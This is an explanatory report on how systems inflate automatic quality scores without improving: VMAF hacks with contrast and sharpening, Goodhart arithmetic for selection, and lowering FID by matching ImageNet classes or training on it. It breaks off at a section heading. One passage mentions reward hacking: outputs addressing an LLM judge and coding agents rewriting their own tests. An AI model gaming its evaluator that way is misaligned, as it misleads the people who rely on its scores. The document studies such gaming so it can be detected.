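# How systems raise automatic evaluation scores without getting better

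## What automatic metrics measure and how optimisation breaks them

An automatic metric is a quality score that a program computes. Developers use these scores to compare video encoders, image generators, translation systems, chatbots and software agents, to choose between versions of a system, and often to train the next version. The score usually stands in for the judgement of careful human evaluators, which is slower and more expensive to get. It can rise while evaluators rate the outputs the same or worse, because the program relies on a limited set of measurements, and some changes to the outputs affect those measurements without improving quality.

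### Contrast and the video score VMAF

An early case comes from video compression. Netflix built VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) to predict how good a compressed video will look to viewers. The program compares each frame with its original, measures lost information, lost detail and motion, and combines these measurements using a regression model that Netflix fitted to viewers' ratings. Scores normally run from 0 to 100. Engineers soon used VMAF to compare codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video.

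In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova and colleagues (2019) found that adjusting a video's contrast before compression could raise its VMAF score. On one clip, histogram equalisation, which spreads brightness values over more of the available range, raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, fell slightly from 0.88 to 0.86. They warned that competitors could use this method to cheat in codec comparisons, but they had not yet asked viewers to judge the adjusted videos.

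In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) searched for settings of common filters that would raise VMAF on 618 videos. The most effective filter, a form of histogram equalisation that works region by region, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. They then had 114 people compare versions of six clips. Processing had raised VMAF on these clips by 46% on average, yet viewers chose the untouched original in 58.3% of its direct comparisons, and most of the methods left visual quality unchanged or lower. However, viewers ranked one tone-mapping method highest of all.

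An original compared with itself scores close to 100, so the 218.8% gain means a score above 300, which is possible only with VMAF's final clipping to 100 switched off. In a published comparison, where clipping would be on, a clip that starts at 68 can gain at most 32 points, though a much smaller gain is enough to change which codec wins.

The cause lies in how VMAF measures lost information. For each patch of the picture, one of its ingredients estimates a gain

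g = covariance(original, processed) / variance(original),

which is roughly the factor by which local detail in the processed frame is stronger or weaker than in the original. Compression smooths detail away, so g normally falls below 1. Multiply every pixel by 1.5 and g becomes 1.5, with no added noise to offset it. The ingredient then exceeds the value it has for a perfect copy, and VMAF rises with it. The ingredient for lost detail has a special rule for contrast enhancement, with the same effect. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explained this and introduced a hardened version, VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It replaces g with the smaller of g and 1, and puts a similar cap on the measure of detail. Li's measurements on one test frame, with clipping off, were as follows.

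| What VMAF scored | Default VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with the AV1 encoder libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom in its VMAF-tuning mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

With the cap on, the order reverses. Li also checked both versions against two collections of viewer-rated videos and found that they agreed with the ratings equally well, so the cap did not reduce accuracy on those videos. But the videos contained compression and scaling and no deliberate sharpening, so the usual test of a metric, its correlation with human ratings, could not have revealed the fault.

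The cap did not stop filters from inflating the score. Siniukov and colleagues combined sharpening with gamma correction, which changes the brightness curve, and raised VMAF NEG by an average of 5.93% over 22 videos and by 23.6% on one of them. That pair of filters came last in their viewer test.

In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) trained only the decoders of three neural image codecs, with VMAF NEG as the sole measure of distortion. On one codec, the score for brightness detail rose from 79.8 to 85.1, while PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel error in decibels (higher is better), fell from 31.6 to 13.9. That drop means the squared error grew to almost sixty times its earlier level. The study includes no viewer ratings, but its sample images are plainly damaged, with horizontal lines covering the decoded pictures.

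Netflix released v1, a new generation of *VMAF* models, in June 2026, according to the news list in the metric's software repository. The video software company Fora Soft reports that v1 has the cap switched on by default, but that most tools still run the older generation. It also reports that NEG closes the easiest loophole, but that the metric can still be manipulated.

### Why developers rely on metrics, and three kinds of them

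Asking people to judge outputs every time is often impractical. A viewer study takes recruitment, payment, attention checks and days of waiting, while a developer may want to compare hundreds of settings in an afternoon, and training may need a score for every one of millions of outputs. In both situations, a program whose scores match people's judgements most of the time is very useful, and the cases in this report are not a reason to do without one.

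Older metrics such as PSNR apply a fixed formula to an output and a reference, but most of the cases below concern newer kinds. Some of these measure the distance between two sets of outputs, such as 50,000 generated images and a collection of photographs. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its position in the network's feature space, and the metric compares the statistics of the two sets of positions. Because the score describes the whole set rather than any single image, it can improve when the mixture of images changes, even if no image looks better.

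Developers build learned scorers by collecting human ratings of individual outputs and fitting a model to predict them. Examples include VMAF, the scorers that rank translation systems, and the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. These scorers can follow human opinion closely on material like their training data, but sharpened video was unlike the material used to train VMAF.

The third kind, the LLM judge, is a large language model instructed to grade an answer or choose the better of two. It needs no new ratings and can handle almost any task that can be described in words, which is why several chatbot leaderboards now use one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a system trained on such a judge optimises for one model's approximation of human values and picks up that model's blind spots and preferences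 in language.

### Gaming, intended or not

A metric's *target quality* is what the metric is meant to measure. *Metric gaming* means raising the metric's score without improving its target quality. A *blind spot* is a kind of change that a metric rewards or ignores although people would judge it differently. Excess contrast was a blind spot for VMAF.

Whether a change counts as gaming depends on the target, and people can disagree about what that is. Li accepted that moderate sharpening may please viewers, and the tone-mapped clips did please viewers in the test. A filter that makes video more enjoyable deserves a higher score if the target is viewers' enjoyment, but not if the target is how faithfully a codec preserves the source video. Netflix therefore kept both versions of VMAF available and recommended NEG for comparing codecs.

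A metric can be gamed deliberately or by accident. A company that adds a hidden sharpening step to win a codec comparison does so deliberately. Fingscheidt and colleagues wanted better pictures, and the horizontal lines were an unintended result of their training procedure. Between these cases are tuning modes that encoder projects offer openly, such as the one in libaom. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* describes a similar mode in another AV1 encoder, which sharpens frames to raise the score without running VMAF. Intent matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change the error in the ranking, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the gaming was deliberate.

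A *held-out evaluator*, meaning a metric, a judge or a group of people that played no part in building, tuning or selecting the system, helps with both. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained small neural networks to alter images before JPEG compression to raise one of four quality metrics. They then had 531 people choose between altered and unaltered versions. The altered image had the better LPIPS score in 90.0% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 32.2%. For VIF, the information measure inside VMAF, the figures were 76.3% and 1.3%. Other metrics usually fell when the target metric rose, and PSNR and SSIM gave the clearest warning. But a held-out metric can miss the problem if it shares the target metric's blind spot. DISTS did not react to images altered to raise LPIPS, possibly, the researchers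 suggest, because the two metrics have a similar structure.

### Four routes to a higher score

Selection is the mildest way to optimise against a metric. A developer generates many outputs, or trains many versions of a system, and keeps the one that scores highest. Selecting among single outputs is called best-of-n selection. Selection does not change the system itself, so it can exploit only the metric errors that occur among the system's ordinary outputs.

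Developers can go further and edit the outputs, filtering or rewriting them in ways known to raise the metric's score, as with contrast in video. Editing requires someone to find the metric's blind spot first, though a search over filter settings can largely automate this.

When a system is trained on a metric, an optimiser changes the system's parameters step by step in whatever direction raises the score. The system can end up producing outputs that no ordinary system would, very different from any example on which people checked the metric. Including other measurements in the training objective can limit this. When Fingscheidt and colleagues gave pixel error and structural similarity a tenth of the weight each, VMAF NEG still rose, to 81.8, while PSNR stayed at 31.1.

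Lastly, a system can raise its score by attacking the evaluator itself, in which case its output doesn't even need to resemble a good one. For example, an answer may contain text addressed to the LLM judge, or a coding agent may rewrite the tests meant to check its work.

Wang and colleagues sort similar material by what the system exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without the proper work, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment in which the test runs. One of these categories can include several routes. For instance, selection, editing and training can all inflate scores by exploiting a judge's preference for long answers.

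### Goodhart's law and the arithmetic of selection

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes it in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law does not give the size of the effect, but that size can be calculated for selection.

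Let the score of a candidate be its quality plus an error:

S = Q + E,

where Q and E are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 candidates therefore scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it, about 1.8. Half the apparent gain is real. A perfect judge, choosing by quality alone, would have gained 2.5.

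If a second metric scores the winner and its errors are independent of the first metric's, it will give the winner 1.8 on average, and the drop from 3.5 is the error that selection added. If the two metrics' errors have the same variance and correlation r, the second score will be about 1.8 × (1 + r). At r = 1 the score doesn't drop, so the second metric is useless as a check, which is the problem with using DISTS to check LPIPS.

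The even split comes from the equal variances. In general the real share of the gain is

variance(Q) / (variance(Q) + variance(E)).

Suppose the candidates become more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 while the error stays the same. The top-scoring candidate of 100 then gains about 2.8 in score but only 0.56 in quality, a fifth as much. A metric that reliably separates good systems from bad ones may therefore rank the leading systems poorly, because the real differences between them are small.

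Selecting from more candidates keeps improving quality, at least when the errors are normally distributed. The best of 10,000 gains about 5.4 in score and 2.7 in quality. This is because a very high score is far more likely to come from moderately high values of both quality and error than from an extreme value of one.

Errors behave differently when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above x shrinks as 1/x³ for large x. The largest error is then around 10 among 1,000 candidates and around 100 among a million, whereas the best quality among a million standard normal draws is still below 5. The winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, and there is little reason for that candidate to be good.

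A rough calculation shows how small the real gain is. A candidate of quality q needs an error of s − q to reach the score s. With this tail, such an error is about 1 + 4q/s times as likely as an error of s. Weighting all candidates by that factor gives the winner an expected quality of about 4/s. The real gain is roughly 0.4 with 1,000 candidates and 0.04 with a million, compared with 2.3 and 3.4 if the errors are normally distributed. As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising while the real gain shrinks towards zero.

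Kwa and colleagues proved a general form of this result. They consider keeping every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold and raising that threshold without limit, which is closely related to taking the best candidate from an ever larger pool. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the kept candidates returns to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as it does for normally distributed errors, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

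Whether a given metric has light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors has to be tested. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two openly available reward models for chatbot answers and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They also note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause.

Light tails are not enough, because both halves of the threshold result also assume that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice. Suppose quality is normal as before, and the metric is exactly right about every candidate except those within one standard deviation of average, for which it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. No tail is heavy, yet the highest scores go to middling candidates with large positive errors, because those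 are far more common than excellent candidates. The winner's expected quality levels off at about 1 however large the pool becomes. VMAF's errors also depended on what it was scoring. They were small on ordinary compressed video and large on the pictures that someone had sharpened to raise the score.

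## Lowering FID by matching ImageNet classes

FID, the most widely used score for image generators, measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real photographs, so lower is better. Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and papers on new image generators still reported it in October 2026. A developer can cut FID by more than half just by choosing which of a generator's images to submit, because the score depends heavily on how often certain objects appear in the images. For portraits, those objects include seat belts and bow ties.

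### The formula

The calculation normally starts with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. A program resizes each one to 299 × 299 pixels and feeds it to Inception-v3, a neural network that classifies photographs. Near its end, the network produces 2,048 maps of the image, each an 8 × 8 grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Averaging each map over its 64 positions gives 2,048 numbers, which are called the image's features.

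The real images thus become a cloud of points in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and the generated images become another cloud. FID summarises each cloud by a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, which needs only the cloud's mean and covariance. The distance between the two Gaussians is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

Here μ_r and μ_g are lists of 2,048 averages, one per feature, for the real and the generated images. The term ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² is the sum of the squared differences between these averages. Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices, tables of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers. Their diagonals hold the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. FID is zero if the two sets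 of images have the same averages and covariances.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the FID formula to work that Maurice Fréchet published in 1957. The formula gives the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one Gaussian into another. For other distributions, it gives only a lower bound on this distance, so FID can be zero for two sets that differ.

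Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, took this to an extreme by starting from 512 images of random noise and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features came close to those of a set of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for fresh photographs. Both values are high because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features. The noise also had an advantage because Chen fitted it to one particular reference set, including that set's chance variation, which fresh photographs cannot match. The experiment proves that the fault exists but provides little evidence about ordinary generators.

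The number of images also affects FID in ordinary comparisons. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) reports an FID of 11.65 for one face generator with 5,000 images per set and 5.30 with 50,000. Replacing the TensorFlow copy of Inception-v3 with the PyTorch copy, whose weights differ, lowered the 5.30 to 3.69. A developer who compares scores from two software packages can therefore report a 30% improvement even if the generator has not changed.

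### Seat belts but no faces

Inception-v3 learned its features from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The classes include 120 breeds of dog and objects such as seat belts, bow ties and oboes, but there is no "person" or "face" class.

FID takes its features from the network's last layer before classification. The network computes each class score as a fixed weighted sum of these features plus a constant, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training therefore has to arrange the features so that such sums separate the classes. The features don't need to retain information that doesn't help with this, such as whether the two eyes in a portrait match. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also calculated a version of FID from the class scores. Across training snapshots of StyleGAN2, an image generator from Nvidia, it correlated almost perfectly with the usual version.

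ImageNet has no suitable class for a portrait, so Inception-v3 responds to whatever else is in the picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting labels "fringe classes". *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Inception-v3 classified one photograph of the first person as "groom", and classified both the second photograph of that person and the photograph of the other person as "microphone". In its feature space, the two "microphone" photographs were more similar than the two photographs of the same person.

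A single feature is enough to show what this does to FID. Suppose the feature is 1 if a portrait shows a seat belt and 0 if it doesn't. With one feature, the formula shrinks to

(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose seat belts appear in 30% of the real portraits and 10% of the generated ones. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1. A feature that is always 0 or 1 and has average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.458 and 0.300. The distance is 0.2² + 0.158² = 0.040 + 0.025, or about 0.065.

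The developer then generates 250,000 portraits with the same generator. About 25,000 of them show a seat belt. The developer submits 15,000 of those and 35,000 portraits without one. Seat belts now appear in 30% of the submitted portraits and the distance is zero, though no face has improved. If the developer had instead taught the generator to draw better faces and left the share of seat belts at 10%, the distance would still be 0.065.

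The real FID uses 2,048 features. None is a pure seat-belt detector, and some may well respond to faces, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the score depends on fringe classes.

### Which parts of a picture affect the score

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first mapped where in a picture a change would alter FID most. A single image has no FID, so they fixed the statistics of 49,999 generated images and added one more. They then calculated how a small change at each of the 64 positions in each of the new image's 2,048 feature maps would affect the FID of the full set. They gave more weight to maps with a stronger effect on FID and summed the weighted maps to produce a heatmap.

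They applied this to portraits from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. The most influential regions usually lay outside the face. They coincided with the object matching Inception-v3's top predicted class, although the heatmap calculation did not use that prediction. Heatmaps averaged over 50,000 portraits also showed the face among the less important regions.

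In generated pictures of cats, the most important regions were on the animals far more often, because ImageNet has several classes of cat. Some background objects, such as washbasins, were also important. To check the method, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of each picture's pixels. Noise in the more important half raised FID more.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, made the same heatmaps for other networks. A newer classifier, trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, had much the same fault as Inception-v3, so using a better classifier does not fix it. For CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the heatmap of a portrait highlighted facial features such as lips and eyes. For DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, the heatmaps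 highlighted the overall structure of the image as well as its main objects.

A heatmap shows where FID is sensitive to small changes, but not how much someone could lower FID by exploiting that sensitivity.

### Choosing images by their classes

To measure this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed only which of its images they scored. They counted how many of 50,000 real portraits fell into each Top-1 class, the class to which Inception-v3 gives the highest probability. They then went through generated portraits and discarded any whose class had already reached its count in the real set, so that both sets had the same number of "seat belts", "bow ties" and so on. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or by 11%. The same procedure lowered FID by 8% to 11% on collections of cats, cars, places and dogs.

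They then matched all the fringe features at once. They generated 250,000 candidate portraits and gave each one a weight. An optimiser adjusted the weights to lower FID, calculated with weighted means and covariances. This took around 100,000 steps, or about two days on one graphics processor. They then drew 50,000 portraits from the candidates, using the weights as probabilities. This is a form of selection, like best-of-n, except that it chooses a whole set. FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78.

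If the portraits had really improved that much, the distance should also fall when measured with other networks. The researchers therefore recalculated it in three other feature spaces that had not been used in the selection. The table gives the results for faces. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Source of the features | What the network learned from | Random portraits | Top-1 classes matched | Candidates reweighted |
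|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (standard FID) | ImageNet classes | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | images without class labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | images with captions | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The gain is smaller when the network used to compute the distance was trained with less reliance on ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 learned the same classes as Inception-v3, and more than half of the false improvement remains when it is used instead, so it would make a poor held-out evaluator.

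Kynkäänniemi and colleagues grant that the 4.3% fall in CLIP distance may reflect a small real improvement. They argue that 4.3% is small even if the CLIP distance generally moves less than FID, because the CLIP distance differed by about 40% between two generators whose quality visibly differed. On the other collections, the CLIP distance fell by 5% to 11%, while FID fell by 42% to 72%.

The researchers compared samples themselves rather than asking viewers to judge the reweighted sets, and found no clear difference in quality. The tenth of candidates with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest contained roughly the same proportions of realistic and visibly damaged portraits, so the optimiser had not lowered FID just by throwing out bad pictures.

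The problem here is that the Inception features describe the wrong things, so replacing the Gaussian summary that Chen exploited with a better formula does not help. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same features without fitting Gaussians, fell by 87.5% on the reweighted faces, although the optimiser had never used it. A variant of KID that can in principle detect any difference between two feature distributions fell by 88.1%.

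Another experiment showed that matching only a few top classes per portrait is enough to lower FID. The researchers reduced each portrait to a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each of its N most probable classes. They then reweighted the candidates until the means and covariances of these lists matched those of the real portraits. This matches how often each class reaches the top N and which classes appear there together, but ignores the probabilities and everything else about the picture. FID, still calculated from the usual features, dropped steeply as N first increased, then levelled off slightly above 1.78. As a control, the researchers matched N classes from the middle of each portrait's ranking instead, which had a much weaker effect. The CLIP distance stayed almost constant.

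All of this required access to the reference photographs and a deliberate search. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call it a mild attack, much weaker than altering the images or the generator to exploit Inception-v3. They did not recommend it as a way to improve models. They worried that, in practice, a generator might match the fringe classes unintentionally.

### Projected FastGAN

They found a likely case in a generator that had already achieved record FID scores. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) passed every image through a network already trained to classify ImageNet and gave the discriminator only the resulting features.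 Combining this method with a small, fast generator called FastGAN produced Projected FastGAN.

On photographs of churches, Projected FastGAN beat StyleGAN2's best FID after training on 1.1 million images, while StyleGAN2 needed 88 million to reach that score. This cut the training time from five days to under three hours. On FFHQ faces, Projected FastGAN reached an FID of 3.39, compared with 3.62 for StyleGAN2.

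Sauer and colleagues did not use Inception-v3 in the discriminator, "to avoid strong correlations with the evaluation metric FID". They used EfficientNet instead, but it had learned the same ImageNet classes. They reported that some of their generated faces had wrong proportions and other faults despite the record score. Some of their animals appeared as "floating heads", sharp cut-outs on a blurred or empty background. They suggested that classifiers hardly need the background to recognise an object, so a discriminator built on one does little to make the generator draw the background well.

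According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, a preference study by Sauer's team found that Projected FastGAN tended to produce worse and less varied faces than StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi's team then compared versions of the two generators with about the same FID and similar variety. The Projected FastGAN faces contained far more distortions, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly better CLIP distance. They attribute this to information about ImageNet classes leaking from the discriminator into the generator, which learned to reproduce the fringe classes of the training photographs.

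Some evidence in the original paper suggests that the lower FID did not come from matching ImageNet classes. Sauer and colleagues also improved FID on paintings and Pokémon, which look little like ImageNet. They then compared two versions of one feature network for the discriminator. The version trained on 400 million captioned pictures gave a slightly lower FID than the version trained on ImageNet, 3.80 against 4.40, and they concluded that low FID does not require ImageNet features. However, a network trained on that many captioned pictures learns to recognise many of the same objects, so its features could still have helped the generator match ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues claim only that some of the gain was false, and the rest may be real.

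Veeramacheneni and colleagues later tested the explanation more directly. They trained Projected FastGAN on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and compared it with DDGAN, a generator that combines a GAN with diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise in steps. Projected FastGAN had the lower FID, 6.36 against 7.64, and its portraits matched the real distribution of Top-1 classes more closely. But DDGAN's portraits fooled volunteers more often. When volunteers tried to pick the real picture from pairs of real and generated ones, they were wrong for 32.5% of the pairs with DDGAN and 20.0% of those with Projected FastGAN.

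The researchers then retrained Inception-v3 to recognise 40 facial attributes and recalculated FID with the new features. DDGAN now had the lower score, 3.15 against 5.60. On FFHQ, the same change put StyleGAN2 ahead of Projected FastGAN, 0.90 against 2.20, where standard FID had put it slightly behind. The formula, the network's design and the generators stayed the same, so the change in ranking is hard to explain unless the ImageNet classes caused the original result.

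FID also disagrees with human judgement for generators other than Projected FastGAN. Stein and colleagues collected 207,000 judgements from over 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four image collections, but GANs often had the lower FID. No existing metric correlated strongly with the human results. The researchers found that differences in how varied the images were did not explain the mismatch, and they named reliance on Inception-v3 as one cause.

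### Monitoring a single generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for some purposes. They write that a very high value reliably indicates failed training, and that the score is dependable for following a training run as it converges. When a developer tries different settings of one system, a lower FID generally seems to mean better images. This judgement rests partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, so it is experienced opinion and not a measurement. It also makes sense in principle, because if two versions of a generator reproduce the fringe classes about equally well, that part of the score cancels out in the comparison. It doesn't cancel out between two different designs when only one has an ImageNet classifier inside its discriminator.

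For such comparisons, they advise checking any gain with a network that was not trained to predict ImageNet classes. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) reports such a check. Its compression method used an ImageNet classifier in training, which might have produced a false gain in FID. The gain remained when the researchers recalculated the distance with SwAV features.

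A more recent result suggests that FID may be less reliable than it seemed even for comparing settings. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) varied only the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Lee and Pak computed FID against six collections of reference pictures. FID improved with more steps, as it should, when the reference was either of two collections of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but it got worse with ImageNet and with two collections of varied everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K. The result for a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney fell in between.

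Lee and Pak relate this to how tightly the reference images cluster in feature space. They measured the distance from each reference image to its 80th nearest neighbour and averaged the negative logarithms of these distances to get the collection's density. Extra steps tended to improve FID more for denser collections, and density accounted for 70.7% of the variation between collections in how FID changed.

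The cause seems to be a trade-off between fidelity and variety. Researchers measure fidelity by precision, the share of generated images that lie near real ones in feature space, and variety by recall, the share of real images that lie near generated ones. On FFHQ, precision alone accounted for 98.9% of the variation in FID, and recall for 67.2%. On COCO, recall accounted for more of the variation (83.3%) than precision did (67.6%). If extra steps improve individual images but make the set less varied, FID against a varied collection can get worse because the lost variety outweighs the gain in fidelity.

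Changing the feature network does not remove this effect. With DINOv2 features, density accounted for 82.7% of the variation, and the effect also held for KID. So a metric without the seat-belt problem can still rise or fall depending on which photographs the developer compares against.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because it comes from one generator and six collections. The two face collections differ so much from the other four that they probably account for most of the correlation. Among the other four, density does not predict well how FID performs. The Midjourney set is less dense than ImageNet or COCO, yet FID performed better on it. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also suit some kinds of picture better than others. Quality was also measured with a model rather than by a panel of people.

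They recommend tightly clustered references such as FFHQ for work with FID. This is sound advice for comparing settings of one generator, which is what they tested, but it is risky for comparing different generators, because on FFHQ class matching cut FID by 66% and Projected FastGAN equalled StyleGAN2's FID.

### Replacing the features

One way to avoid problems caused by what a network learned is to use no trained network. Veeramacheneni and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD), which uses fixed filters to split each image into 256 bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. It calculates a Fréchet distance for each band and averages the results, without using classes. When they repeated the reweighting experiment with StyleGAN2 faces, FID fell from 4.28 to 2.03 and the distance in DINOv2 features fell by 1.5%, while FWD rose by 17.8%. On both CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, FWD and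 the DINOv2 distance ranked Projected FastGAN below the model it was compared with.

The metrics disagreed on aerial photographs of wheat and rye fields, which are unlike anything in ImageNet. FID put Projected FastGAN far ahead of DDGAN, 4.7 against 26.2, and the DINOv2 distance also put it ahead. FWD put DDGAN slightly ahead, 1.36 against 1.44, and the volunteers also leaned towards DDGAN, with error rates of 57% for its images and 50% for Projected FastGAN's. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so people could hardly tell either generator's fields from real ones. The sample was small, with 50 volunteers and just over 1,000 answers for the faces and fields together. Still, the test shows that FID's large gap did not correspond to any difference the volunteers could see.

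FWD also produces errors. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared FWD scores for four versions of Stable Diffusion with user ratings from a public website. The users had rated other images from the same models.

| Version | FID | DINOv2 distance | FWD | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.9 | 124.9 | 17.5 | 14% |
| 2.1 | 15.4 | 132.0 | 21.2 | 22% |
| 3.0 Medium | 18.7 | 158.6 | 6.6 | 45% |
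| 3.5 Large | 17.9 | 157.8 | 5.0 | 61% |

The version that users rated worst has the best FID. The reference pictures came from a varied collection of captioned web images, so the effect Lee and Pak describe may have contributed to this mismatch. FWD ranks the two newest versions correctly but reverses the two oldest. Because its filters don't recognize objects, it might also miss errors that barely change the frequency bands, such as an extra finger.

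Most researchers have kept the Fréchet formula and added other feature networks. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) scores its ImageNet generators with the usual Inception features and adds a distance in DINOv2 features as a check. The main score in *FeaTok* (2026) averages Fréchet distances over six feature spaces. Each distance is divided by the distance between ImageNet's training and validation photographs, so a value of 1 means the generated images are as close as real photographs. The paper still reports ordinary FID for comparison with earlier work, and the best large models score 1.02, 1.04 and 1.05 on it.

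*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) finds that agreement between feature-based metrics and human judgement depends strongly on the network that supplies the features. Averaging distances from several networks limits how much any one network can distort the result. If Inception-v3 supplied one of six equal distances, and class matching cut that distance by 66% without changing the others, the average would fall by 11%. It would fall further if several of the six networks had learned ImageNet classes.

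## Training image generators directly on FID

Training on FID changes the generator itself, unlike selection, which can cut FID by two thirds, as the reweighted portraits showed. Researchers long thought such training impractical, but in April 2026 a team found a practical method and used it to give a small generator a lower FID than real photographs have. Some generators trained this way make pictures that people prefer, while others with equally low scores make pictures with visible faults.

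### Keeping statistics over a large pool

Training adjusts a generator's parameters to lower a number called the loss. After each batch of outputs, a program calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of every parameter on the loss. The FID formula allows this calculation, but a reliable FID takes about 50,000 images because it depends on the covariances of 2,048 features. A training batch typically contains between 64 and 1,024 images, and calculating gradients through 50,000 at every step would be too expensive for most developers.

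Early attempts therefore used the FID of a single batch. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, added FID to the usual loss of several GANs, and one GAN's FID fell from 22 to 11. But single-batch estimates are noisy. When Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, tried them on a stronger generator, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

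Their own method, FD-loss, calculates the score over a large pool of recent images but the gradient only for the current batch. One version stores the features of the last 50,000 generated images, and each new batch of 1,024 replaces the oldest 1,024. It computes FID for the whole pool but treats the older features as fixed numbers, so it calculates gradients only for the new images.

The other version stores no features. It keeps a running mean μ and a running table M, which holds the average product of each pair of features, and updates both after every batch:

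μ ← 0.999 μ + 0.001 μ_batch

M ← 0.999 M + 0.001 M_batch

The covariance is then M − μμᵀ. In both versions, training at this stage uses only the mean and covariance of the real photographs' features, not the photographs themselves.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to generators that other researchers had already trained. Their main test case, pMF-B, makes an ImageNet picture in a single pass through a network with 118 million parameters. With a pool of 5,000 images, its FID fell from 3.31 to 1.05, and with 50,000 it fell to 0.89. A pool of 500,000 did worse, with an FID of 1.22, because many of the stored features came from an outdated version of the generator. Running averages gave the lowest FID, 0.81.

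ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which were kept out of the training set, score 1.68. By FID, then, the generator's images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. Yet people can still easily tell generated images from real ones, as Yang and colleagues point out. The comparison also favours the generator, because its training pushed it towards the exact statistics that FID uses as a reference.

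### Six feature spaces

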